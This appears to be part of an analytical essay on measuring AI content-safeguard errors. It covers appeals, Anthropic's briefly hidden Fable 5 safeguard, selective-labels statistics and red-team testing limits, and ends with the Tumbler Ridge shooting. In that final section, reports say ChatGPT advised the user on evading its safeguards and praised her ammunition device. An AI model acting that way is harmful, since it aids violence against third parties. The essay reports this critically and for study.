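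To narrow the range much, someone has to review the bans that nobody appealed, because their share of all bans is exactly the gap between the two bounds. Reviewing appeals more carefully would make little difference. Suppose Anthropic drew 2,000 unappealed bans at random, had experienced staff review them as if each user had appealed, and found that 40 were wrong. That is 2%, and the usual 95% margin of error would put the figure for all unappealed bans between about 1.5% and 2.7%. With the overturned bans added, the share of all bans that were wrongful would lie between about 1.8% and 3%. Reviewing about one case for every 200 appeals the company received would have shrunk the range from 97 percentage points to little more than one. Separate samples for misuse, region and terms-of-service bans would be more useful, because only the misuse sample bears on harm.

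Such an audit would miss some mistakes because the user isn't there to explain. If a security tester was attacking a client's network with permission, the contract that proves it is probably not in the conversation, and an auditor might well uphold the ban. Anthropic could address this by inviting a random sample of banned users to appeal and promising them a quick answer. Some still wouldn't reply, but Anthropic would know how many, and it could compare the appeals it invited with those people filed unprompted.

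These calculations also count a ban as "wrong" only if auditors find that the usage policy doesn't justify it. If the policy forbids something harmless, auditors will count the resulting bans as correct. They still wouldn't know what the banned users would have done with their accounts, which is part of the wider problem of selective labels.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

People can appeal only if they know that a company has acted against them. For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately withheld this knowledge from people affected by one of its safeguards.

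When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it notified users whenever a question about biology or hacking went to the fallback model, then Opus 4.8. Anthropic also restricted help with developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips that train them, because it worried about speeding up rivals whose safety measures might be weaker than its own. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

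Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page system card that describes how it tested the model. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage, in which the company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 to speed up some training software, and the classifier wrongly classifies her as a competitor. She gets a mediocre answer. She may conclude that the problem is hard, that she described it badly, or that the model isn't very good at this kind of work. She probably won't think to appeal, and even if she suspects the safeguard, she can't show that it was involved. Another researcher may get a mediocre answer for ordinary reasons and blame the safeguard. Anthropic would therefore miss most of the classifier's real mistakes and receive some complaints about mistakes that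 never happened.

The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) argues that complaints about earlier classifiers had helped Anthropic make them more precise. A hidden safeguard, it says, removes both that information and much of the incentive to improve, and the restriction could expand without outsiders noticing. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one commenter on the essay described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that, without the notice, the commenter would not have detected the switch.

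The backlash began within hours of the launch. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), it centred on the paragraph in the system card rather than on bad answers people had received. Critics included researchers who distrust Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, there might have been no objections, whatever the safeguard's error rate.

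Anthropic backed down almost immediately. Its *System Card* (2026) records in the 11 June entry that the hidden safeguard had become a fallback to an Opus model, like the other safeguards. The company told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

Anthropic described a trade-off between secrecy and breadth in a statement that Willison reproduces. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by trying different wordings until they learn which ones trigger it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard gives attackers much less to go on, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, launch it sooner and, by its own account, produce very few false positives, though users couldn't detect them. When Anthropic gave up the secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but users could now report them.

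Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of "very few". The company could have checked it by having staff read a sample of the flagged requests, so some correction is possible even when a safeguard is hidden. But the staff would have had to guess whether the woman with the training software was an academic or a competitor, whereas she could have told them in an appeal.

A visible fallback also lets people measure over-blocking without waiting for complaints. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, 20.9% of the attempts set off a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Some of these may not have been mistakes, since the tasks may include security work that Anthropic means to block. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester who ran the same tasks would have seen only a lower score.

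Anthropic changed its response to the flagged requests but kept the restriction on AI development, which Willison would have preferred it to drop altogether. A more polite notice doesn't resolve their disagreement about whether helping with AI development is harmful enough to restrict.

### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

Anthropic restored Belo's accounts, but neither news report mentions any change to a rule or a classifier. Another payments company with similar traffic could lose its accounts for the same reason.

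In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, upheld a ban but criticised the system that had produced it. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta that the posts were credible threats and justified a permanent ban.

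But Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board concluded that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It also found that Meta had restricted the account ten times before the ban, and that each restriction only stopped the user from streaming live. Instagram had no penalty between that and a permanent ban. The Board suggested intermediate penalties, such as a period in which users can read but not post. It noticed that Meta's pages give different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five strikes on one page and ten on another. It also asked Meta to give banned users detailed reasons and let them explain their side in writing.

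Changes like these would affect every Instagram user, though the outcome of the case stayed the same. They mostly concern the response, the clarity of the rules and the speed of review. The Board did not dispute Meta's definition of a violent threat.

Meta doesn't have to accept such advice. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, but a response doesn't always lead to a change. One recommendation did lead Meta to give users more specific notices when it removes posts that a government has reported as illegal. The Board also can't hear ordinary users' appeals against account bans. Meta chose to send it this case, and more than 750 people submitted comments, many about their own bans, which they couldn't get anyone to reconsider.

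Europe's dispute bodies take cases from ordinary users, but they often lack the material to review them. Appeals Centre Europe made roughly 10,300 decisions in a year, and 72% were *default decisions*, in which it found for the user because the platform hadn't supplied the content. A default decision may get someone's account back, but it contains no reasoning about the case, so the platform can't learn from it what went wrong. The problem is worst for banned accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the ban in 35% of those.

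Decisions that give reasons are more useful. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues argue that platforms could use them to clarify policies that moderators apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and improve training. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, one of the dispute bodies, so they have an interest in the system's success, but the figures they report reflect poorly on it. The decisions aren't binding, and TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90% of its cases, while Meta did so in about 13%.

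A group of similar appeal decisions can show where the fault lies. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and overturned 65, which looks more like a recurring problem than unrelated mistakes. Users chose to bring these cases, so the platforms' error rate for all such removals may be much lower. The centre mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, so it would usually uphold a removal that correctly applied a bad rule. Its overturns are therefore evidence that moderators or software misapplied the rules.

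This limits what most appeals can reveal about a harm concept. According to Stieffatre, the European Commission found that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, not the law. The Oversight Board can go further than Appeals Centre Europe because it also judges Meta's rules against international human rights standards. Reviewers at an AI company who can apply only the usage policy will uphold bans that the policy clearly requires, even if many people appeal with good reasons. If 200 security testers send in contracts showing that they had permission to attack a network, the reviewers may still have to reject every appeal. The contracts are evidence that the rule is too broad, but the rule will change only if someone counts them and reports the total to the people who write the policy.

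## Why the outcomes of blocked requests stay unknown

An appeal can show that a company broke its own rules by blocking a request, but not what the user would have done with the answer. If a chatbot refuses to name the most poisonous plants in an English garden, nobody will find out whether the user wanted to remove them or poison someone. The company sees the consequences only of the answers it gives, so it has no outcomes for the requests it thought most dangerous. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*.

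### The bail example

The best-known case is bail. Judges in the US decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether he would miss his court date or commit another crime. Court records later show whether a released defendant did either, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. This makes it hard to test whether an algorithm would decide better than the judges, since there is no outcome to check when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed.

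Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the problem as a short equation:

Y = Z × Y\*

For a chatbot, Y\* is 1 if answering the request would lead to harm and 0 if it wouldn't. Z is 1 if the company answered the request and 0 if it blocked it. Y is the recorded outcome, which equals Y\* when Z is 1 and is always 0 when Z is 0. A recorded zero can therefore mean either that the request was harmless or that the company blocked it, and anyone who reads every zero as "harmless" will conclude that all the blocked requests were safe.

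Leaving out the blocked cases doesn't solve the problem either. Judges notice things that aren't in the file, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If 10% of released defendants with a certain record miss their court date, the rate for jailed defendants with the same record could well have been higher had they been released, because the judge may have seen something worrying. It could also have been lower, if the judge was prejudiced. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for example if the people denied bail would have stayed out of trouble.

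### Ten thousand requests, two possible worlds

Suppose a company receives 10,000 borderline requests about poisons. Its classifier blocks 2,000 of them, and 8 of the 8,000 it allows lead to harm. Assume for now that the company hears about every harm. These records are consistent with blocking having prevented 100 harms or 2.

| | 100-harm world | 2-harm world |
|---|---|---|
| Harms from the 8,000 allowed requests | 8 | 8 |
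| Harms the 2,000 blocked requests would have caused | 100 | 2 |
| Harm rate among allowed requests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm rate among blocked requests | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share of all potential harms that blocking prevented | 93% | 20% |

In the 100-harm world the classifier is very good, since the requests it blocks are 50 times as dangerous as the ones it allows. In the 2-harm world it does no better than blocking a fifth of requests at random. The company can't tell which world it is in. With a hundred times as much traffic, it could measure the harm rate for allowed requests very precisely, but it would still learn nothing about the blocked ones.

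Without further assumptions, the company can only put limits on the harm rate for all 10,000 requests. If none of the blocked requests would have caused harm, the rate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. If all of them would have, the rate is 2,008 in 10,000, or about 20%. The gap between the limits is the share of requests the company blocked, just as the gap for wrongful bans was the share of bans that nobody appealed. A company that blocks almost everything in a field, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, learns almost nothing from outcomes about how dangerous those requests were.

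Even these limits are optimistic, because an AI company seldom learns of an injury, whereas courts record every missed hearing. If the company learns of one harm in ten, its 8 known harms imply a total of about 80. If it doesn't know what share it learns of, the allowed requests could have caused any number of harms, and the upper limit rises from 20% to 100%. For a chatbot, Z should therefore be 1 only when the company answered the request and found out what followed.

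### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this effect, which is called *performative prediction*. One of its examples is US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 students a 40% chance of dropping out. The school helps them all, and 20 drop out instead of 40. Judged by these results, the model would seem to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, though it was right about what would have happened without the help. If the school retrained the model on these results, the model would rate similar students as fairly safe, and the school might withdraw the help that had lowered the risk.

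Reports to the police raise the same difficulty. Suppose a classifier flags a man's messages as preparation for an attack, staff alert the police, an officer visits him, and no attack follows. The officer may have prevented an attack, or the man may have been writing a thriller. Either way, the company records a warning and no attack. If it counted all such cases as false positives, warnings that prevented attacks would lower the classifier's measured precision.

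Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recalls that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public can react to a forecast in ways that make it false. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes, even when the predictions influence them. But such predictions may be useless. If depositors were so nervous that a bank's chance of failing always equaled the official forecast, a forecast of 50% for every bank would be right on average, and half the banks would fail. A forecast of 0% would be just as accurate, and no banks would fail.

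To find out whether a warning system helps, researchers have to compare people who received the help with similar people who didn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin's schools suggested little or no effect. Researchers could not have learned either result from the accuracy of the predictions alone.

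### Retraining on the cases that got through

A company that retrains its classifier only on requests with known outcomes can make the classifier worse with every round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a very small example, which is easiest to follow in terms of loans.

A lender has two kinds of applicants, marked x = −1 and x = 1. Nine in ten are of the x = −1 kind. Every applicant of either kind would repay, but the lender doesn't know this. Its model has one adjustable number, θ, which can go from 0 up to some maximum, and it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as

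P(repays) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The lender accepts anyone whose estimate is at least 50%. When θ is 0, the model gives everyone an estimate of 50%, so the lender accepts them all. Raising θ raises the estimate for x = 1 and lowers it for x = −1. If the maximum θ is 5, the estimates there are 99.3% and 0.7%.

A lender that could see everyone's outcome would set θ to 0, because any increase makes the estimate worse for nine applicants out of ten. Suppose the lender instead starts with θ at 1. It rejects every x = −1 applicant, so it sees outcomes only for x = 1 applicants, all of whom repay. The largest allowed θ fits those results best, so retraining moves θ to 5. The model now looks almost perfect, since it predicted that 99.3% of the accepted applicants would repay and all of them did. But it gives the other nine tenths of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, when all of them would have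 repaid, and the lender never discovers the mistake because it never accepts any of them.

Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The example is extreme because the model has only one adjustable number, so evidence that one group is less dangerous automatically makes the model rate the other as more dangerous. A more flexible model could learn about each group separately, but a real classifier also applies what it learns from some requests to others. If its data include thousands of harmless questions in everyday language and none in technical language, because it blocked those, it may come to treat technical language as a stronger sign of danger.

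To correct for this, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected cases in the training data and treat their outcomes as unknown within limits. The lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant. Training then penalises the model for roughly the worst error possible within those limits, but uses the real outcomes for accepted applicants. In the loan example, even the widest limits, 0% and 100%, would bring θ down to about 0.1. The model would then give the rejected group a 47% chance of repaying, which is far less wrong than 0.7%. But 47% is still below the cutoff, so the lender would keep rejecting these applicants unless it could narrow the limits.

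To narrow these limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants repay at similar rates, so an accepted applicant's record is evidence about similar applicants who were rejected. They tested this in a simulation of lending based on American credit scores. After 400 rounds of retraining, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest to the model that complete information would have produced. However, they had given the method the correct figure for how quickly repayment rates can change from one applicant to a similar one. A lender with a fixed cutoff can't work out that figure from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

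The assumption is less likely to hold for chatbots. Questions about the safe dose and the lethal dose of a drug may differ by a single word, and that word may change who is likely to be asking.

### Releasing some blocked requests at random

The most direct solution is to let a few blocked requests through at random and see what happens. If the company with 10,000 requests about poisons released 20 of the 2,000 it had blocked, the chance of at least one harm would be

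100-harm world: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

2-harm world: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

A harm would therefore be strong evidence for the 100-harm world. The absence of harm would be weaker evidence against it, and a company that had thought the two worlds equally likely should still give the 100-harm world a probability of about 27%. If the company heard of only one harm in ten, its chance of noticing one in the 100-harm world would fall from 64% to about 10%, so it would learn little from a release unless staff could follow up.

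Payment companies already experiment in this way. Stripe uses models to block payments that look fraudulent, so it doesn't see the outcomes of the payments it blocks. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (Manapat) describes how adding randomness to live decisions lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data to train the next one. The release rate can vary with the score. If a company releases one in 10 of the requests just over the threshold and one in 100 of the higher-scoring ones, each harm in the first group counts as 10 and each harm in the second counts as 100. If it never releases the highest-scoring requests, it can't use weighting to estimate how much harm they would have caused.

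When Stripe lets a bad payment through, somebody loses money but can get it back. In the 100-harm world, releasing 20 requests about poisons would on average injure one person, who is probably not the user and, unlike someone who joins a drug trial, has not agreed to take part in an experiment. A company that released requests at random would also be giving answers it believed it should refuse, which is harder to defend than an honest mistake.

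Even if 100 of the blocked requests would have led to harm, the classifier also turned away 1,900 people whose requests were harmless. If the company never tests its blocks, it may keep turning such people away for years without knowing whether the blocks protect anyone. It will also probably loosen the classifier at some point after complaints, which would release hundreds of formerly blocked requests at once. If that decision is wrong, the company will have less warning than a trial of 20 requests would give. Random release is therefore easiest to justify for requests that the company already plans to allow, where the worst plausible result is minor and staff can intervene.

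### Learning without releasing anything

Companies can sometimes estimate how many blocked conversations would have led to harm by comparing reviewers who already differ in strictness. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 flagged conversations at random. The strict one allows 600, and 3 of those lead to harm. The lenient one allows 800, and 13 of those do. The 10 extra harms among 200 extra conversations suggest that about 5% of the conversations on which the two would disagree are dangerous. Researchers have used the random assignment of judges in bail cases in much the same way. This method can't estimate how many of the 200 conversations that even the lenient reviewer blocks would have led to harm.

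It also assumes that the lenient reviewer allows everything the strict one would, and more. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which this fails. Each judge hears the cases of 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 590 people liable, 570 of them negligent and 20 careful. Another finds 510 liable, 330 of them negligent and 180 careful. The apparently stricter judge caught 240 more negligent people and wrongly blamed 160 fewer careful ones, but anyone who looked only at the totals would think that the 590 were the same 510 plus 80 borderline cases. Content reviewers surely also differ in skill as well as strictness.

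Another approach is to narrow the range with an explicit assumption. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how much the blocked cases could differ from allowed cases with the same recorded features, then calculate the range of possible outcomes. If the blocked requests about poisons were between one and ten times as dangerous as the allowed ones, blocking prevented between 2 and 20 harms, and the overall harm rate is between 0.1% and 0.28%. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as 20%.

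Staff can also start with how many harms the blocks must prevent to be worthwhile, then work out how dangerous the blocked requests would have to be. If the company thinks 2,000 blocks are worthwhile only when they prevent at least 10 harms, blocking is justified if the blocked requests are at least five times as dangerous as the allowed ones. Staff can then debate whether they are. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar calculation for an Australian bank whose credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They worked out how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear. Such calculations put nobody at risk, but the company can't tell from its records whether the blocked requests are 5 times as dangerous or, as in the 100-harm world, 50 times.

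Controlled tests of how much a model helps people, often called *uplift trials*, avoid the problem of missing outcomes by studying volunteers. Researchers might give 80 volunteers a difficult laboratory planning task that resembles a dangerous one but is safe. Half can use only a search engine, and the other half can also use the model without its safeguards. If 10 of the 40 succeed with the search engine and 22 of the 40 with the model, the model has raised the success rate from 25% to 55%. Records of blocked requests never contain this comparison with what would have happened otherwise. But the trial doesn't show how many of the people who send such requests want to hurt anyone, or whether they would manage the later steps, so it can't show how much harm 2,000 blocked requests would have led to.

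Finally, a company can run a new classifier in the background, where it scores requests without blocking them. Anthropic did this in December 2025 with traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system would have refused 0.05% of requests. If a new classifier flagged 100 of the 8,000 allowed requests about poisons, including 6 of the 8 that led to harm, staff would know that switching it on would have stopped 6 harms and blocked 94 harmless requests. They would learn nothing about the 2,000 requests that the existing classifier had blocked. Staff also can't tell from the test how people will respond to being blocked, and attackers may reword their requests.

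### Where one harm would be too many

D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a decision's importance is a reason to evaluate it carefully but can also make it harder to evaluate. Requests that could help someone start an epidemic are the extreme case, and most of these methods can't be used for them.

The company could not justify releasing a random sample of these blocked requests to see what happens. Suppose one in a million would lead to an attack that killed 100,000 people. Releasing 20 would cause two deaths on average. It would also be nearly useless as a test, because the chance of any attack would be only one in 50,000, so the company would almost certainly see no attack whether or not its blocks were needed.

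Comparing lenient and strict reviewers is also ruled out, because it works only if some reviewers allow requests that others would block. A company that found such differences between its reviewers in this area should remove them immediately, without waiting for the results. Background scoring is acceptable only while another safeguard keeps blocking requests, so staff can compare the two systems' decisions but not the outcomes.

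Calculating statistical limits is safe but provides very little information here. Rambachan and colleagues assume that every kind of case has some chance of getting through, and a company that blocks every request about enhancing a virus has no allowed cases to reason from. The remaining option is to run uplift trials with harmless stand-in tasks and carefully chosen volunteers. These trials can show that a model would make an attack easier, but evidence about whether anyone would attempt one is more likely to come from intelligence agencies and historians of terrorism than from a company's logs.

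### What a record of zero incidents shows

Companies sometimes point out that nobody has caused a disaster with their models. How reassuring this is depends on how many chances there were for one to occur. If the chance of harm on each occasion is p, the chance of no harm in n independent occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so someone who has seen no harm in n occasions can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

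Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to get harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, the rule puts its rate of harmful answers below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given true rate would pass without giving any harmful answers.

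| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test that finds no harmful answers is good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about very rare ones. If evaluators thought a model was equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts, seeing none in 520 prompts should make them about 93% sure of the lower rate. If the choice were between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would make them only about 56% sure of the lower rate. They would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts.

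Those figures also assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what real users send. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur calculates that a set's effective size is only about 29% of its nominal size, so 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Some published results can't be interpreted at all. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0%, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, doesn't establish that there were no failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials would also be reported as 0% if rounded to the nearest whole percent.

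Records from actual use cover far more interactions, but hardly anyone checks them for harm. A company with a million conversations about medicines and no reported injuries might claim that the injury rate is below three in a million. If the company would hear about only one in 100 injuries, the upper limit is 100 times higher, or three in 10,000. If it can't estimate the share it would hear about, it can't calculate a limit from the lack of reports.

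For catastrophic misuse, the number of conversations may be the wrong sample size, even if it is a billion. Few people want to release a nerve agent, and fewer still have the skill to use a chatbot's help. If five capable groups had tried with a model's help and all had failed, the relevant sample size would be five, and the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. If the company's safeguards had refused all five groups, their failure would not show what they could have done with the model's answers.

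Better testing can partly make up for small numbers. Kaur imagines a team of expert testers who would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. For a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, one failed attempt by that team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set. To know the team is this good, the company has to try the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

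Evaluators may also want to know how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. A method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates this from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If staff read 10,000 sessions with a coding agent and find 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough.

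The method needs a person or procedure to decide whether each session contains a failure, so a session with a harm that staff don't recognise counts as clean and lowers the limit.

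## Judging a decision by what happened afterwards

Some harms are too public for a company to miss. After a mass shooting, police and journalists look for the attacker's accounts, and the company can compare its earlier decision with what the user went on to do. But by then everyone who judges the decision knows the outcome, and knowing an outcome changes how people judge.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

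In June 2025 a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but made no *referral*, or report to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

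On 10 February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at her former school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the June account if it found it today. Its revised criteria allow for a user who is dangerous but never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. She dated work on the criteria to "several months ago", when OpenAI consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. That was before the attack, so the attack can't have prompted the whole revision. She also credited "continued learnings" without dating them, so it isn't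 clear whether the criteria in force on 9 February would have led to a referral.

If the new criteria would have caught the account, OpenAI could have found it before the attack by applying them to its old bans. O'Leary doesn't mention such a search. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that by March, OpenAI had been asked to review its earlier flags for cases that should be referred to the police.

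### Which layer was at fault

Of the five faults that can lead to the same injury, a missing category is the easiest to rule out here. OpenAI's rules covered the messages, its software flagged them, and its reviewers agreed that they broke the rules. The dispute is about the threshold for a referral and the response. The ban closed one account but did nothing to protect the people around her.

A referral threshold sets both how strong the evidence must be and what kind counts, and OpenAI's revision changed what kind counts. If the reviewers in June were looking for a target, a weapon and a date, accepting weaker evidence of each might not have helped, because someone can plan an attack without mentioning any of them to a chatbot.

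The families' lawsuits describe a different failure. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported a complaint alleging that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), complaints filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and political relationships overruled them. If so, the criteria may have been adequate and the mistake lay in who had the final say, which new criteria wouldn't correct. The quoted finding includes "credible" but not "imminent", so OpenAI's account of its reasons could also be true.

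Later reports concern the model's answers. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles reporting that ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom, advised the user on how to avoid its safeguards, and called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" before suggesting improvements. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide tactics that could meaningfully enable violence, so if these reports are accurate, the model misapplied a sound rule. Calling the police sooner might have saved lives but would not have corrected the model's answers.

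Outsiders can't settle much of this without the records. British Columbia's attorney general told reporters that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with the user, and OpenAI challenged that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

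### How an outcome changes the judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of knowing an outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four results had been. Fischhoff didn't tell one group the result. He told each of the other four groups that a different one of these results had happened, so most of these students believed something false.

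Students who had heard no result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were about 21% and 38%. Students also thought that details of the story were more relevant when they fitted the supposed result. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still gave inflated figures. This tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened is called *hindsight bias*.

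After the shooting, journalists found photographs of Van Rootselaar at a gun range and a game she had made on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. Both now look like warnings, but OpenAI's reviewers may not have seen either in June. The messages they did see probably also look more like preparation to a reader who knows about the school shooting.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related mistake in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition and chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the man recovers, and in the other he dies. The students who rated the decision knew everything the doctor knew, including the 8% death rate, yet they rated it better when the man recovered. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern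 in other medical decisions and in bets for money. Most students who were asked whether they should take the result into account thought they should not.

*Outcome bias* can occur even when people know the odds, as the students did when they were given the 8% figure. Someone could estimate accurately how dangerous the June messages looked and still condemn the decision because eight people died. One check is to imagine the same decision about a user who then did nothing. OpenAI has very probably banned other people over violent messages without telling the police. If its reasoning about Van Rootselaar was careless, the same reasoning was careless in those cases too, though hardly anyone will ever complain about them.

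Not everyone agrees that blame should ignore results. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and would think less of him if he didn't. Thomas Nagel added a driver who has neglected to check his brakes. If no child runs into the road, he is guilty of minor carelessness, but if one does, he will blame himself for a death, although he did nothing different. Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*.

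Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. An apology could be fitting even if the decision had been defensible, as it would be for Williams's driver. But a company rewriting its criteria only needs to decide which rule would work best for the next thousand accounts. Those users won't share Van Rootselaar's history, and for this purpose her case matters only as evidence of how dangerous such accounts are.

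### Whether the bar was too high in June

The original decision is defensible. The attack came almost eight months after the ban. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiring in it and allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025. If she had no definite plan in June, the reviewers were right that an attack wasn't imminent.

It is also hard to tell from text alone who is dangerous. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who thinks current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. He would look for patterns across several sessions. OpenAI had several days of messages, which is some evidence of a pattern, though a novelist might also write for that long.

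The police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and temporarily removed guns from it. Perhaps a report from OpenAI would have told them little they didn't suspect.

That last point can also support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had the messages, and the police knew about the guns and the mental health crises. Suppose the messages alone suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and a history like hers made an attack 20 times as likely. The combined chance would be about 1 in 50. A company that refers a case only when its own evidence is convincing will withhold weak evidence that the police could have combined with what they knew. Anyone could have made this argument in June 2025, without knowing about the shooting.

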